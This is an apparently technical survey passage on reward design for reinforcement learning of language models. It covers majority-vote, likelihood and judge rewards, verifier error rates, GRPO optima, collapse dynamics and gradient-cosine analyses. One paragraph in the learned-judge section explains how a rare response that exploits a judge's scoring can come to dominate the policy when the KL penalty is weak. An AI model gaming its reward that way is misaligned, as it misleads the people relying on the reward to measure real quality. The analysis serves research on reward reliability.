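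The cost of the search depends on coverage, which they measure as

C = average over prompts of 1 / π_0(y* | x)

where y* is the starting model's most probable response. If y* has a probability of 1/100 on half the prompts and 1/10,000 on the other half, C is 5,050, so the badly covered prompts account for nearly all of it.

Huang and colleagues prove a lower bound for any method that learns about the starting model only by sampling responses and reading their probabilities. To succeed on all but a share ε of prompts, such a method needs, in the worst case, a number of samples roughly proportional to C/ε². Sampling many responses per prompt and fine-tuning on the most probable one comes close to this bound.

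The bound concerns how much sampling is needed to find the model's most probable response, which may be wrong. That amount can be enormous. The earlier 200-token text has a probability of about 10⁻³¹, so sampling would almost never produce it. Huang and colleagues therefore also analyze a looser target that accepts any response whose probability is close to the highest. Voting is easier because only the final answer has to recur, and many different texts can lead to it.

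Reinforcement learning can sometimes avoid the bound because it samples from the updated policy. Huang and colleagues prove this for an algorithm that adds a bonus for exploring new responses, provided the set of possible models has a suitable structure. GRPO has no such bonus, so their guarantee does not cover it.

### With a reference answer

A reference answer sets a target that does not depend on what the policy currently writes. In the table above, the gold reward therefore raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.30, even though the policy gives another answer a higher probability. A wrong reference does as much damage on its own prompt as a wrong vote does.

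Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works out the optimum for GRPO with a gold reward and a penalty tied to the starting model. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, σ = √(p(1 − p)), so the advantages of a correct and a wrong response differ by 1/σ. If p_0 is the starting success rate and p the rate after the previous round, then

new odds of success = p_0/(1 − p_0) × exp(1/(βσ))

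Starting from 0.40 with β = 1, success rises to 0.84, then 0.91, then 0.96, and approaches 1. Without dividing by σ, it would rise to 0.64 and stay there. Since σ is never above 0.5, the division at least doubles the effective size of the reward. A strong penalty still limits the gain, and with β = 5 success settles at about 0.50.

Mroueh proves that if p_0 is between 0 and 1, every value at which this process can settle is above p_0. But the process may not settle. With β = 5 and a starting rate of 0.001, the success rate would jump to 0.35 and then fall back to 0.0015. The analysis omits GRPO's clipping, which would limit such jumps.

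If the starting model never succeeds on a prompt, the predicted success rate stays at zero, so gold rewards also depend on coverage. Mroueh trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, and its average success rate on test questions, measured with 50 samples each, rose from 21% to 37.5%. Among the few questions he followed individually, those with no initial successes barely improved. But with the β of 0.1 that he used, the formula predicts almost perfect success on any training question that the model initially solves even 1% of the time. The experiment therefore supports the predicted direction of change more than its predicted size.

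Reference-likelihood rewards have the same fixed target but act on the reasoning. With the log-probability reward, a frozen scorer and β = 1, the optimum is

π*(z | x) ∝ π_0(z | x) × π_0(a | x, z)

By Bayes' rule, the policy learns to reason as the starting model does when it goes on to write the reference answer. Unlike a gold reward, this reward can differ between pieces of reasoning even when no sampled answer is correct.

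The target includes the reference's wording. In the 8/5 example, the reference had a probability of 0.05 after decimal reasoning and 0.50 after fractional reasoning. If the starting model uses each kind of reasoning half the time, the optimum uses fractions 91% of the time. True accuracy falls from 72.5% to 54%, assuming the answers after each kind of reasoning stay the same.

### With a learned judge

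With a judge, the formula multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(score difference/β), so the policy shifts toward responses that the judge scores higher. These can include good responses that the policy rarely writes and a vote would reject. In the bicarbonate example, the judge's wrong verdict raised a response's reward from 0.71 to 1. With β = 0.1, that error makes the response about 17 times as probable as an identical one that the judge scored correctly.

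The formula also shows how a rare flaw can come to dominate the model's output. Suppose one response in a million exploits the judge and scores 1 point above all the others. The optimal policy writes such responses about 2% of the time at β = 0.1 and more than 99% of the time at β = 0.05. A KL penalty tied to the starting model can therefore protect against rare exploits, but only while β is large enough relative to the scores.

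### How problems push one another

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers a theory of why training with majority voting on one set of prompts can ruin answers to others, which none of the results above explains. The theory is meant to explain a finding by He and colleagues that runs with 128 or fewer training problems stayed stable while runs with 512 or more collapsed.

Ding's basic model has N yes-or-no problems. The policy answers "yes" to problem i with probability p_i = σ(z_i), where

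z_i = u_i + λv

The parameter u_i affects only problem i, while v affects all of them, with a strength of λ. In a language model, v could stand for a preference for short answers or for a particular number. With votes among three rollouts, the average push on a problem's z_i is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The gradient points toward the answer to which the policy currently gives the highest probability. It is zero when that answer's probability is 50%, strongest at 79%, and fades as it approaches 100%.

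Suppose half the problems lean toward "yes" and half toward "no", so their pushes on v cancel. Now suppose random sampling tilts v slightly toward "yes". Problems that lean toward "yes" become more confident, and those that lean toward "no" become less confident. Below 79% confidence, a problem's push on v grows with its confidence, so the net push is toward "yes" and the tilt grows. Above 79%, the push shrinks as confidence rises, so the tilt fades.

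Whether the tilt flips any answers depends on a race. Each problem's own parameter receives only 1/N of the training signal, while v receives the signal from every problem. With more problems, each takes longer to pass 79%, which gives the tilt more time to grow. Collapse becomes likely above about

N_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln(F_max/F_start))

problems, where δ is the size of the random tilt, F_start is the initial push and F_max is its peak. In Ding's simulations with λ = 0.1, this threshold was 189 problems when the preferred answers started at 54%, 536 at 62%, and 8,740 at 75%. A starting model with high entropy has more undecided problems, so it collapses with fewer. When every problem started above 79%, no answer flipped, even in much longer runs.

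In simulated runs that collapsed, the vote reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%, because every problem ended with the same answer. The majority answer changed on many problems, which violates the sharpening theorem's first assumption. In the same model, gold rewards would still push a problem that had moved toward a wrong answer back toward its reference answer, so the collapse could not last.

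### Removing the shared direction

Ding tested the mechanism on two-layer Transformers that take six digits as input and must decide whether the first three have a larger sum than the last three. After brief training with labels, the models were 82 to 92% accurate. They then trained on majority votes alone.

One version of the network processes each input twice, the second time with the two halves swapped, and subtracts the second output from the first. The subtraction cancels any change that shifts all outputs equally, which removes the shared direction. None of the 168 runs with this version collapsed. Ding then restored a shared direction by adding an output bias. When the bias was strong enough, 335 of 336 runs collapsed.

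The restoration runs isolate the shared direction better than the subtraction runs do. The subtraction also builds in the fact that swapping the halves reverses the answer, which helps the network generalize. In Ding's theory, generalization itself protects against collapse, because learning on one problem makes the policy more confident in its existing answers to others. If this effect is strong enough, adding problems no longer causes collapse. The added bias in the restoration runs leaves generalization almost unchanged.

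The ordinary network also behaved as the theory predicts. In one setting, none of six runs collapsed with 16 problems, while all six did with 512 or more. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the same network less certain, increased collapses from 29 of 42 runs to 34 and then 37.

Training can also fail without a shared preference for one answer. As a proposed remedy for that preference, Ding added a bonus for keeping "yes" and "no" balanced across each batch. With a large enough weight on the bonus, none of 24 runs ended with one answer for everything, but accuracy still fell to chance. The networks had settled on confident, balanced answers that followed some pattern unrelated to the task.

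The theory is less successful at predicting individual outcomes. Ding's best predictor, which used measurements taken before reinforcement learning, was right about whether most runs would collapse in 71% of cases, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73%. The predictor did rank runs well by risk. For one network, the theory predicted almost no growth in the tilt, but 17 of 42 runs collapsed. Ding attributes part of the general underprediction to changes in how problems affect one another during training. Ding did not test a pretrained language model, so the explanation for the results of He and colleagues remains a plausible hypothesis.

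## How often each reward is right, and which way its errors push

Every reward is sometimes wrong. Researchers measure its error rate by comparing it with human labels or gold rewards. More recently, they have also compared the updates that different rewards produce.

### False positives, false negatives and J

A *false positive* is a reward of 1 for a wrong rollout, and a *false negative* is a reward of 0 for a correct one. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong rollouts that get a 1, and the false-negative rate is the share of correct rollouts that get a 0. Together they give

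J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

J, or Youden's index, is a correct rollout's chance of a reward minus a wrong rollout's chance. It is 1 for a perfect reward, 0 for one unrelated to correctness, and negative if wrong rollouts are rewarded more often than correct ones. If errors are random, the average gap in reward between correct and wrong rollouts shrinks from 1 to J. GRPO uses only the differences in reward within a group, so its average update, before division by the standard deviation, is also multiplied by J.

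Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, give an example of each error. A rule-based checker may reject 12/36 because the reference answer is 1/3, while a language-model judge may accept a wrong solution because of a superficial cue. Gupta and Joshi list the rates that Cai and colleagues measured on MATH-500, a 500-problem test set drawn from MATH, along with rates from other audits:

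| Reward | False positives | False negatives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model verifier, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model, on deliberately corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Weaker rubric judge of Mahmoud and colleagues, medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| The same judge, science | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

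The rubric judge's rates are for single criteria and are measured against a panel of stronger models, so they are not directly comparable with the other rates.

The effect of these rates depends on how often the policy is right. Suppose 20 of 100 rollouts are correct. The rule checker rewards about 18 of them and none of the wrong ones. The language-model verifier rewards about 17 correct rollouts and 27 wrong ones, so most of the rollouts it rewards are wrong. The average update still favors correct answers, because a correct rollout has an 84% chance of a reward and a wrong one has a 34% chance.

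*Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that random errors change only the speed of learning as long as J is positive, so accuracy should still rise. It should drift when J is 0 and fall when J is negative. According to Gupta and Joshi, the paper's experiments on Python tasks matched the predicted direction, but scores also depended on the type of error. At J = 0.3, policies scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

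*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested the claim about speed by adding errors to gold rewards on GSM8K for two small Qwen models. The loss in accuracy persisted even with many more rollouts per prompt. A KL penalty tied to the starting model is one reason to expect a lasting loss. With β = 1 and a starting accuracy of 0.30, the optimal accuracy is 0.54 under a gold reward, 0.51 at the rule checker's J and 0.41 at the language-model verifier's J.

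### Rule checkers mostly reject, learned judges mostly accept

Gupta and Joshi report that when rule checkers accept a mathematics answer, they are right at least 99% of the time, but that they reject 7 to 14% of correct answers on average, and 42 to 65% on general science questions. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) also found that they reject equivalent answers written in other formats, and that this does more harm as the policy gets stronger.

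Many of these failures are trivial. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, so every rejection is an error. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. For one of them, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. It could accept an expression but reject the same expression followed by a period. Policies do not produce such variants at the rates in Xin's test, so these figures are not false-negative rates for training. The same failures can affect a majority vote, since a checker that treats "5" and "5." as different answers splits the votes for 5.

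Xin also found false positives in a checker that treats numbers within 0.01% of each other as equal. It accepted every off-by-one answer when the reference answer was 10,000 or more, such as 10,001 for 10,000, but none when the reference was smaller.

Unit tests for code tend to err by accepting incorrect programs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gave HumanEval, a set of programming problems, 80 times as many tests. Measured pass rates fell by up to 28.9%, because the original tests had missed errors in many programs. Reference solutions can also be wrong, as 11% of HumanEval's are.

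Learned judges usually accept too many wrong answers, although AceMath-7B-RM is an exception. The tendency is extreme when the judge has no reference answer. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a language model that checked its own answers to OlympiadBench competition problems flagged only 9 to 13% of the wrong ones, so its J cannot exceed 0.13. Nearly all of its rejections were right, and the paper proposes learning from them alone.

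An audit covers only one set of responses, but the policy's responses change during training. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that works without reference answers. It rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong responses but only 17% of a stronger model's.

A judge's accuracy on a fixed set also does not always predict how well it trains a policy. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen policies with different rubric judges and compared each judge's verdicts with those of three frontier models. An 8-billion-parameter policy scored 0.37 on HealthBench when trained with GPT-OSS-20B as the judge and 0.46 with Grok 4.20, although GPT-OSS-20B agreed better with the frontier models. Agreement still helped identify very poor judges. The judge with the lowest agreement on hard prompts (an F1 score of 0.54) produced weak policies and left the smallest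 policy well below its starting score.

Plesner and colleagues point out that F1 counts every criterion equally, while the reward weights them. F1 also counts errors that are the same for every rollout on a prompt, even though these errors have no effect in GRPO.

### How well RLPR's reward ranks responses

RLPR's reward is a mean probability, so it has no false-positive rate without a cutoff. Yu and colleagues instead measured its ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct response gets a higher reward than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They built the test as follows:

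1. Sample eight responses per prompt from a publicly released reasoning model, using general questions from WebInstruct and mathematics questions from DeepScaleR.
2. Have people mark each response as correct or wrong.
3. Keep 50 random prompts from each dataset that have both correct and wrong responses.
4. Rank the eight responses to each prompt by reward, and compare the ranking with the human labels.

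On the general questions, RLPR's reward reached about 0.90, compared with 0.61 for a rule checker and 0.69 for the 1.5-billion-parameter verifier of Ma and colleagues. On mathematics, the rule checker scored 0.95 and the verifier 0.92. RLPR's reward beat the verifier there too, by at least 2%, even with probabilities from a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model.

For a reward of 0 or 1, ROC-AUC equals (1 + J)/2, so these results can be compared with the earlier ones. On general questions, the rule checker's J is 0.22 and the verifier's is 0.38. On mathematics, the rule checker's J is 0.90, the same as in the MATH-500 audit.

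The verifier's low score on general questions is striking because Ma and colleagues built it from the same collection of questions. But the test is small, with at most 400 responses per dataset. The scorer also did not write the responses, so the test does not show how the reward behaves once a policy trains on its own scores. ROC-AUC also ignores the size of the differences between rewards, which affects training with GRPO.

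Yu and colleagues also found that reward and length were only weakly correlated among responses to the same prompt, with an average rank correlation of −0.06.

### Wrong labels, correct rewards

Consensus rewards have two accuracies, one for the pseudo-label and one for the rewards computed from it. When Zuo and colleagues started training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were.

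A small example gives almost the same figures. It has eight questions with 16 rollouts each. On three questions the vote is right, so all 48 rewards are correct. On each of the other five, every rollout is wrong. Two rollouts share an answer, which wins the vote, and the other 14 all give different answers. Those 14 correctly get a reward of 0, so only two rewards per question are wrong. In total, 3 of 8 labels (37.5%) and 118 of 128 rewards (92.2%) are correct.

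Wrong answers were similarly scattered in the real run, where the most common answer made up only 16.6% of the starting model's predictions. *TR-ICRL* (2026) found a similar gap between label and reward accuracy. On AIME 2024, 16.56% of labels and 71.71% of rewards were correct, and on AIME 2025, 20.00% of labels and 73.33% of rewards were correct.

The 92% makes the reward look better than it is. On the five questions with a wrong vote, every rollout that gets a 1 is wrong. The two rollouts that get a 1 each have a GRPO advantage of +2.65, whereas gold rewards would all be 0 and produce no update. If one of the other 14 rollouts were correct, it would also get a 0, and J on that question would be −2/15. A majority vote therefore has a J of 1 on some questions and a negative J on others, and averaging over all rewards hides this difference.

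The gap between reward accuracy and label accuracy should also close as the policy's rollouts agree more often. If all rollouts on a question agree, their rewards are all right or all wrong, depending on whether the label is right. In the run by Zuo and colleagues, reward accuracy fell from an initial 92% but stayed above 75%, while label accuracy rarely passed 50%.

Sampling more rollouts does not correct a vote when the policy's most probable answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* concludes that these errors generally cannot be identified without outside information, because a large wrong majority looks just like a large correct one.

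### Comparing updates instead of rewards

TTRL raised the maj@64 of the same Qwen model on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%, although the sharpening theorem assumes that no majority answer can improve. That assumption would hold if a wrong vote simply trained the policy to repeat its mistake. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains the improvement by looking at the whole batch. All prompts change the same parameters, so the combined effect of all the wrong labels matters more than the effect of each one on its own prompt.

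They computed the gradient of each response's log-probability and compressed it to 65,536 numbers. The update under any reward is a sum of these gradients weighted by the advantages, so they could compute the gold update and the update under any other reward from the same responses. They could then compare the updates' directions by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

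A raw cosine is hard to interpret, because most of a prompt's gradient is specific to that prompt. Even two gold updates from different prompts had a cosine of only 0.37 to 0.84, depending on the model. Wilson and colleagues corrected for this noise by splitting the prompts at random into halves A and B and measuring three cosines:

- X, between the majority-vote update on A and the gold update on B
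- Y, between the gold updates on A and B
- Z, between the majority-vote updates on A and B

The corrected cosine is

c = X / √(Y × Z)

The noise in one half is independent of the noise in the other, so on average it does not affect their dot product. But it makes the updates longer, which lowers every cosine. This reduces X by one factor for the gold update and another for the majority-vote update. It reduces Y by the gold factor twice and Z by the majority-vote factor twice, so the square root of YZ contains each factor once. Dividing X by that square root cancels both factors and estimates the cosine that an unlimited number of prompts would give.

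For a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, X was 0.834, Y was 0.842 and Z was 0.831, which gives c = 0.997. Across five Qwen and Llama models before training, c was between 0.997 and 1.013. (An estimate can exceed 1, the maximum for a true cosine.) All the intervals included 1, although the widest, for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, ran from 0.92 to 1.07.

The comparison leaves out prompts whose gold rewards are all equal, because they have no gold update. That left 164 of the 256 prompts in the main batch. The five wrongly labeled questions in the example above would all be left out, although majority-vote training would still use them. When Wilson and colleagues put such prompts back, c was 0.985, still within error of 1. But the majority-vote update grew from 1.14 to 1.62 times the length of the gold update, and its component at right angles to the gold update grew from 0.43 to 0.75 times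 that length. These prompts therefore add a good deal of movement that is absent from gold training, even if that movement has no consistent direction.

### Why errors can cancel

When vectors point in unrelated directions, the length of their sum grows with the square root of their number. When they share a direction, it eventually grows in proportion to their number. For B vectors of typical length s, with an average cosine of ρ between pairs,

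length² = B × s² × (1 + (B − 1) × ρ)

Even a small ρ matters in a large batch. Suppose gold gradients have a ρ of 0.02, 30% of prompts have wrong labels, and each wrong label adds an error at right angles to the gold update and as long as a typical gold gradient. The total error, as a fraction of the gold update's length, is then:

| Prompts in the batch | Errors unrelated (ρ = 0) | Errors share a direction (ρ = 0.02) |
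|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.22 | 0.35 |
| 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.30 |

Unrelated errors fade as the batch grows, while errors that share a direction never fall below 0.30 in this example.

Wilson and colleagues measured ρ in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Between gold gradients, ρ was 0.022 on prompts where the majority was right and 0.0066 on prompts where it was wrong. For the majority vote's errors, ρ was 0.0004 or less, about the same as for a random reward.

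A prompt's own label had little effect on how training changed the model's output on that prompt. In batches of 64 to 128 prompts, the prompt's own gradient caused less than 1% of the change. In the first training batch, the majority answer was wrong for 76 prompts. The majority-vote update still raised the expected gold reward on 82% of them, according to a first-order estimate, because the other prompts in the batch had more effect than the wrong label.

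### Which rewards have errors that share a direction

Wilson and colleagues then compared several rewards on the same responses from the 1.7-billion-parameter model:

| Reward | Wrong rewards | Corrected cosine with gold | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 | 0.989 to 1.006 |
| Reward model (GRM-Llama3.2-3B) | n/a | 0.982 | 0.974 to 0.991 |
| Self-certainty vote | 23.3% | 0.975 | 0.955 to 0.984 |
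| Intuitor, length-controlled | n/a | 0.969 | 0.955 to 0.971 |
| Random vote | 18.9% | 0.961 | 0.942 to 0.989 |
| Intuitor | n/a | 0.902 | not given |
| Response length | n/a | −0.415 | −0.458 to −0.399 |

The self-certainty vote rewards the answer with the highest combined self-certainty, and the random vote rewards the answer of one randomly chosen rollout. On average, the random vote gives each answer a reward equal to its share of the group, as a soft vote does. The result of 0.961 therefore suggests that a soft vote follows the gold direction slightly less closely than a hard vote, even though it penalizes a correct runner-up less.

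Wilson and colleagues attribute the shortfalls to biases that apply on every prompt, such as a bias toward frequent or confident answers. A majority vote has no such bias. It gives the same rewards as gold whenever the majority is right, and its errors on the remaining prompts have little in common. However, most of the shortfalls are small. A cosine of 0.982 is an angle of 11 degrees, and 0.969 is 14 degrees.

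Intuitor's result depends heavily on the model. With length controlled, its cosine was 0.94 to 0.97 on the Qwen models but 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models. The Llama models were the only instruction-tuned ones, so the difference could come from either the model family or the tuning. Without the length control, the cosine was only 0.54 on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

To separate the number of errors from their pattern, Wilson and colleagues flipped some of the gold rewards, either at random or by a rule that picked the longest correct and the shortest wrong responses:

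| Rewards flipped | Cosine, random flips | Cosine, flips by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.003 | 0.773 |
| 20% | 1.011 | 0.287 |
| 30% | 1.036 | −0.129 |

Randomly flipping rewards at a rate ε multiplies the average update by 1 − 2ε, which is J, and leaves its direction unchanged. The estimate at 30% is noisy, so it is reported without an interval. Flipping the same share of rewards according to length turns the update away from the direction the gold reward gives. J therefore describes the effect of random errors well but can be badly misleading when errors follow a pattern.

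The length rule may exaggerate the contrast. A response's gradient is a sum over its tokens, so long responses probably have larger gradients. Flipping the longest correct responses would then reverse the largest contributions to the gold update. Flipping long responses on some prompts and short ones on others would show how much of the effect comes from the shared direction.

Errors that share a direction don't necessarily do serious damage, because their size matters too, as the formula implies. The reward model's errors had a ρ of 0.054, slightly above the 0.048 for flipping 10% by length, but its cosine was 0.982, compared with 0.773 for the flipping.

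Wilson and colleagues did not test a reference-likelihood reward. Its bias toward the reference's wording could push rewards the same way across many problems if, for example, most reference answers in a dataset are fractions. RLPR's low correlation with length suggests that it at least avoids a length preference, the most damaging preference in the table.

### From one update to a training run

Two rewards can produce similar updates and still lead to different policies. Wilson and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model once with gold rewards and once with majority votes, using the same prompts in the same order. At step 20, the majority-vote update still had a corrected cosine of 1.000 with gold. On a single batch, the two directions differed by 14 degrees. At step 10, even gold updates agreed so poorly with one another that c could not be estimated, and they could not explain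 why.

Majority-vote training corrected some wrong majorities on problems outside the training set. Of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start, and 13 of these (20%) had a correct one by step 20, compared with 7% from resampling alone. Only 3 of the other 68 went from right to wrong.

But training with gold rewards led to higher held-out majority accuracy. On all of MATH-500, maj@64 rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority-vote rewards and to 84.5% with gold rewards. The gap was much smaller for single rollouts, whose accuracy rose by 23.7 points with majority-vote rewards and 26.2 points with gold rewards. Doubling the prompts per batch in the majority-vote run did not clearly close the maj@64 gap, so random errors within each batch are probably not the cause.

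One possible cause is that errors add up over time. Between steps 3 and 11, the average cosine between errors at different steps was 0.030, compared with 0.001 for a random reward and 0.400 for gold gradients. The sum of the errors grew slightly faster than it would have if they were unrelated. The extra movement from prompts without a gold signal may also contribute. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

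The labels also need to be recent. At step 20, Wilson and colleagues relabeled the same responses with the starting model's majority answers. These were correct on 33% of prompts, close to the current policy's 35%, but the resulting update had only 63% of the gold component, compared with 98% for current labels. Taking votes from an older copy of the policy, as one version of Co-rewarding does, could reduce the gold component in the same way, although that copy is updated during training.

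The evidence from training is limited to one Qwen model, with two runs per reward and at most 26 steps. Qwen models sometimes improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. The cosines describe raw gradients, which the optimizer rescales for each parameter before updating the model. The majority-vote run's entropy rose sharply after step 15, and Wilson and colleagues did not analyze what followed. In Ding's theory, a shared tilt starts small and grows over many updates, so its near absence in the first 20 steps does not rule out a later collapse.

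## Training comparisons on the tasks the model was trained on

The most direct test of a reward is to train the same model on the same prompts several times and change only the reward. Few experiments are this controlled. Researchers often compare their own runs with models that others trained, and a "gold" baseline may use anything from exact string matching to a checker that recognizes equivalent formulas.

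### Likelihood and gold rewards on short answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained two instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, on mathematics problems with short answers. The problems came from two datasets, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000). All the reinforcement learning runs used RLOO with 32 rollouts per prompt and a weak KL penalty. The table gives percent accuracy on held-out problems, first with greedy decoding and then with sampling at temperature 1. Each reinforcement learning figure is the average of two runs.

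| Reward | Llama, MATH | Qwen, MATH | Llama, DeepScaleR | Qwen, DeepScaleR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 17.1 / 10.8 | 21.2 / 16.6 | 10.1 / 5.2 | 14.0 / 11.0 |
| Gold | 42.7 / 41.4 | 55.9 / 55.4 | 28.6 / 28.5 | 38.3 / 38.6 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | 44.2 / 41.4 | 56.5 / 53.3 | 31.8 / 28.5 | 38.7 / 36.8 |
| Mean token probability (RLPR) | 44.0 / 38.4 | 57.4 / 47.3 | 30.8 / 21.7 | 39.2 / 28.8 |
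| Log-probability | 43.3 / 34.7 | 56.8 / 44.2 | 32.4 / 18.0 | 37.9 / 25.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, no reasoning | 14.4 / 10.0 | 18.3 / 12.0 | 9.9 / 5.1 | 11.5 / 6.5 |

With greedy decoding, models trained with the likelihood rewards scored between 0.4 points below and 3.9 points above those trained with the gold reward. Kwiatkowski and colleagues write that all the likelihood rewards beat the gold reward, but log-probability fell slightly short for Qwen on DeepScaleR. With four rollouts per prompt instead of 32, the gold reward beat log-probability in three of the four settings. The safest reading seems to be that the two kinds of reward perform about equally well.

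The rewards differ much more under sampling than under greedy decoding. With sampling, the probability reward stayed within about 2 points of gold, while log-probability fell 7 to 13 points behind. A policy trained on log-probability keeps some probability on every plausible answer, so sampling sometimes picks one of the less likely answers, which greedy decoding ignores. Such a policy may look weak when test answers are sampled, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues suspect that this is why Tang and colleagues found plain log-probability disappointing on MATH.

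The decoding method also affects the case for JEPO, which Kwiatkowski and colleagues ran only with four rollouts per prompt. They saw no strong difference between JEPO and log-probability under greedy decoding and concluded that JEPO's extra complexity was not worth it. Under sampling, however, JEPO scored 3.5 to 6.2 points higher than log-probability in all four settings.

Perplexity gives nearly the opposite ranking. For Llama on MATH, the perplexity of the reference answers was 67 before training. It fell to 13.9 with gold rewards, 7.1 with probability, 3.0 with mean token probability and 2.2 with log-probability, compared with 2.6 for supervised fine-tuning. For Qwen on DeepScaleR, training with gold rewards raised perplexity from 13 to 35, while greedy accuracy rose from 14% to 38%. A few confident mistakes can produce this combination, because they lower accuracy only slightly but lower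 log-probability a great deal. Part of the perplexity gap between methods comes from scoring each answer after a single piece of reasoning. Averaging the answer's probability over 32 pieces cuts the probability-trained Llama's perplexity on MATH from 7.1 to about 3.7, which is still higher than the 2.0 or so for log-probability training.

The accuracy gains are probably smaller than the table suggests. Kwiatkowski and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the reference exactly, both in training and in testing, and they limited training responses to 1,024 tokens. They measured 21% accuracy on MATH for the untrained Qwen model. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 63% for the same model with a standard evaluation suite, higher than any trained model in the table. Much of the apparent improvement presumably comes from the policy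 learning to present its answers in the expected form.

Tang and colleagues used a better checker, based on the algebra program SymPy, for both the gold reward and the test. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on the MATH training problems, then trained them on MATH with reinforcement learning, using four rollouts per prompt. At 8 billion parameters, the model trained with gold rewards did better on the training problems, but the one trained with JEPO reached about the same accuracy on the test problems. Tang and colleagues conjecture that the gold-reward model had overfitted the training prompts. At 70 billion parameters, JEPO reached about 70% on the test set, modestly higher than gold rewards, though its policy had also moved further from the starting model. This is stronger evidence for likelihood rewards, because the gold reward and the test both accepted equivalent answers that JEPO's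 reward would have missed.

### Proofs and long responses

No simple rule can check a proof, so gold rewards can't be used, and supervised fine-tuning on the reference text is the natural baseline. Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained the same two models on about 50,000 proofs from NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics problems with solutions, and on about 50,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of instructions with mostly long responses. They used four rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. The table gives the perplexity of held-out reference answers (lower is better), followed by the average length of the reasoning in tokens, including its tags.

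| Reward | Llama, proofs | Qwen, proofs | Llama, Alpaca | Qwen, Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 3.62 / 474 | 3.27 / 226 | 3.85 / 134 | 4.04 / 84 |
| Probability | 3.62 / 470 | 3.27 / 225 | 4.84 / 59 | 3.66 / 17 |
| Mean token probability | 3.05 / 9 | 2.78 / 10 | 2.59 / 9 | 2.46 / 15 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 / 9 | 2.77 / 5 | 2.56 / 14 | 2.44 / 17 |
| JEPO | 3.04 / 34 | 2.78 / 14 | 2.57 / 15 | 2.45 / 17 |
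| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.04 / 5 | 2.77 / 5 | 2.56 / 5 | 2.44 / 5 |

The probability reward left both models practically unchanged on proofs, as expected from a reward so close to zero. On Alpaca, it made Llama worse and Qwen somewhat better, perhaps because some Alpaca answers are short enough to give a usable signal.

The log-probability reward matched supervised fine-tuning to two decimal places in every column. It matched because training almost eliminated the reasoning, which made the method close to supervised fine-tuning.

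In Kwiatkowski and colleagues' results, the mean token probability reward was clearly worse than the log-probability reward only in perplexity on short answers. Its perplexity was within 0.03 of log-probability's on every long-answer task, and it beat log-probability under sampling on every short-answer task. The paper concludes that only log-probability rewards do well in every setting, which understates how well the mean token probability did.

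Perplexity is also a narrow measure of a proof or an essay, because it reflects how well the policy predicts one reference text, not whether the policy's own proofs are valid. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes perplexity directly. Nobody graded the proofs or responses in this experiment.

### Why the reasoning shrinks

On short-answer problems, log-probability rewards shortened the reasoning early in training, but its length later recovered. Gold and probability rewards did not cause this dip. On long-answer problems, log-probability rewards shortened the reasoning within a few dozen steps, and its length did not recover.

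Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested several explanations, starting with whether the untrained models predict reference answers better after short reasoning. For 100 problems from each dataset, they sampled 1,000 pieces of reasoning and correlated their length with the log-probability of the reference answer. Within a problem, the correlation was negative on average for both MATH and the proofs. It was slightly positive when they pooled all the proof problems, but RLOO only compares rollouts on the same prompt, so the negative correlation is the one that affects training. The correlation disappeared when they used probabilities instead of log-probabilities, which fits the absence of a dip under the probability reward.

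They then tried to keep the reasoning long, either with a stronger KL penalty or with a penalty for each token below a minimum length, set between 100 and 500 tokens. The length penalty was sized to cancel what the policy had gained by shortening its reasoning. Both methods kept the reasoning from collapsing but made the reference answers less probable, so the reasoning was not helping, at least at that stage of training.

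In a third test, Kwiatkowski and colleagues examined whether the models were simply unused to writing a proof after reasoning. They sampled reasoning from the untrained Llama model and fine-tuned the model to write the reference proofs after this reasoning, without training the reasoning itself. Reinforcement learning from this starting point still shortened the reasoning, but the length settled at 100 to 200 tokens. Perplexity again only matched that of supervised fine-tuning with the same amount of compute.

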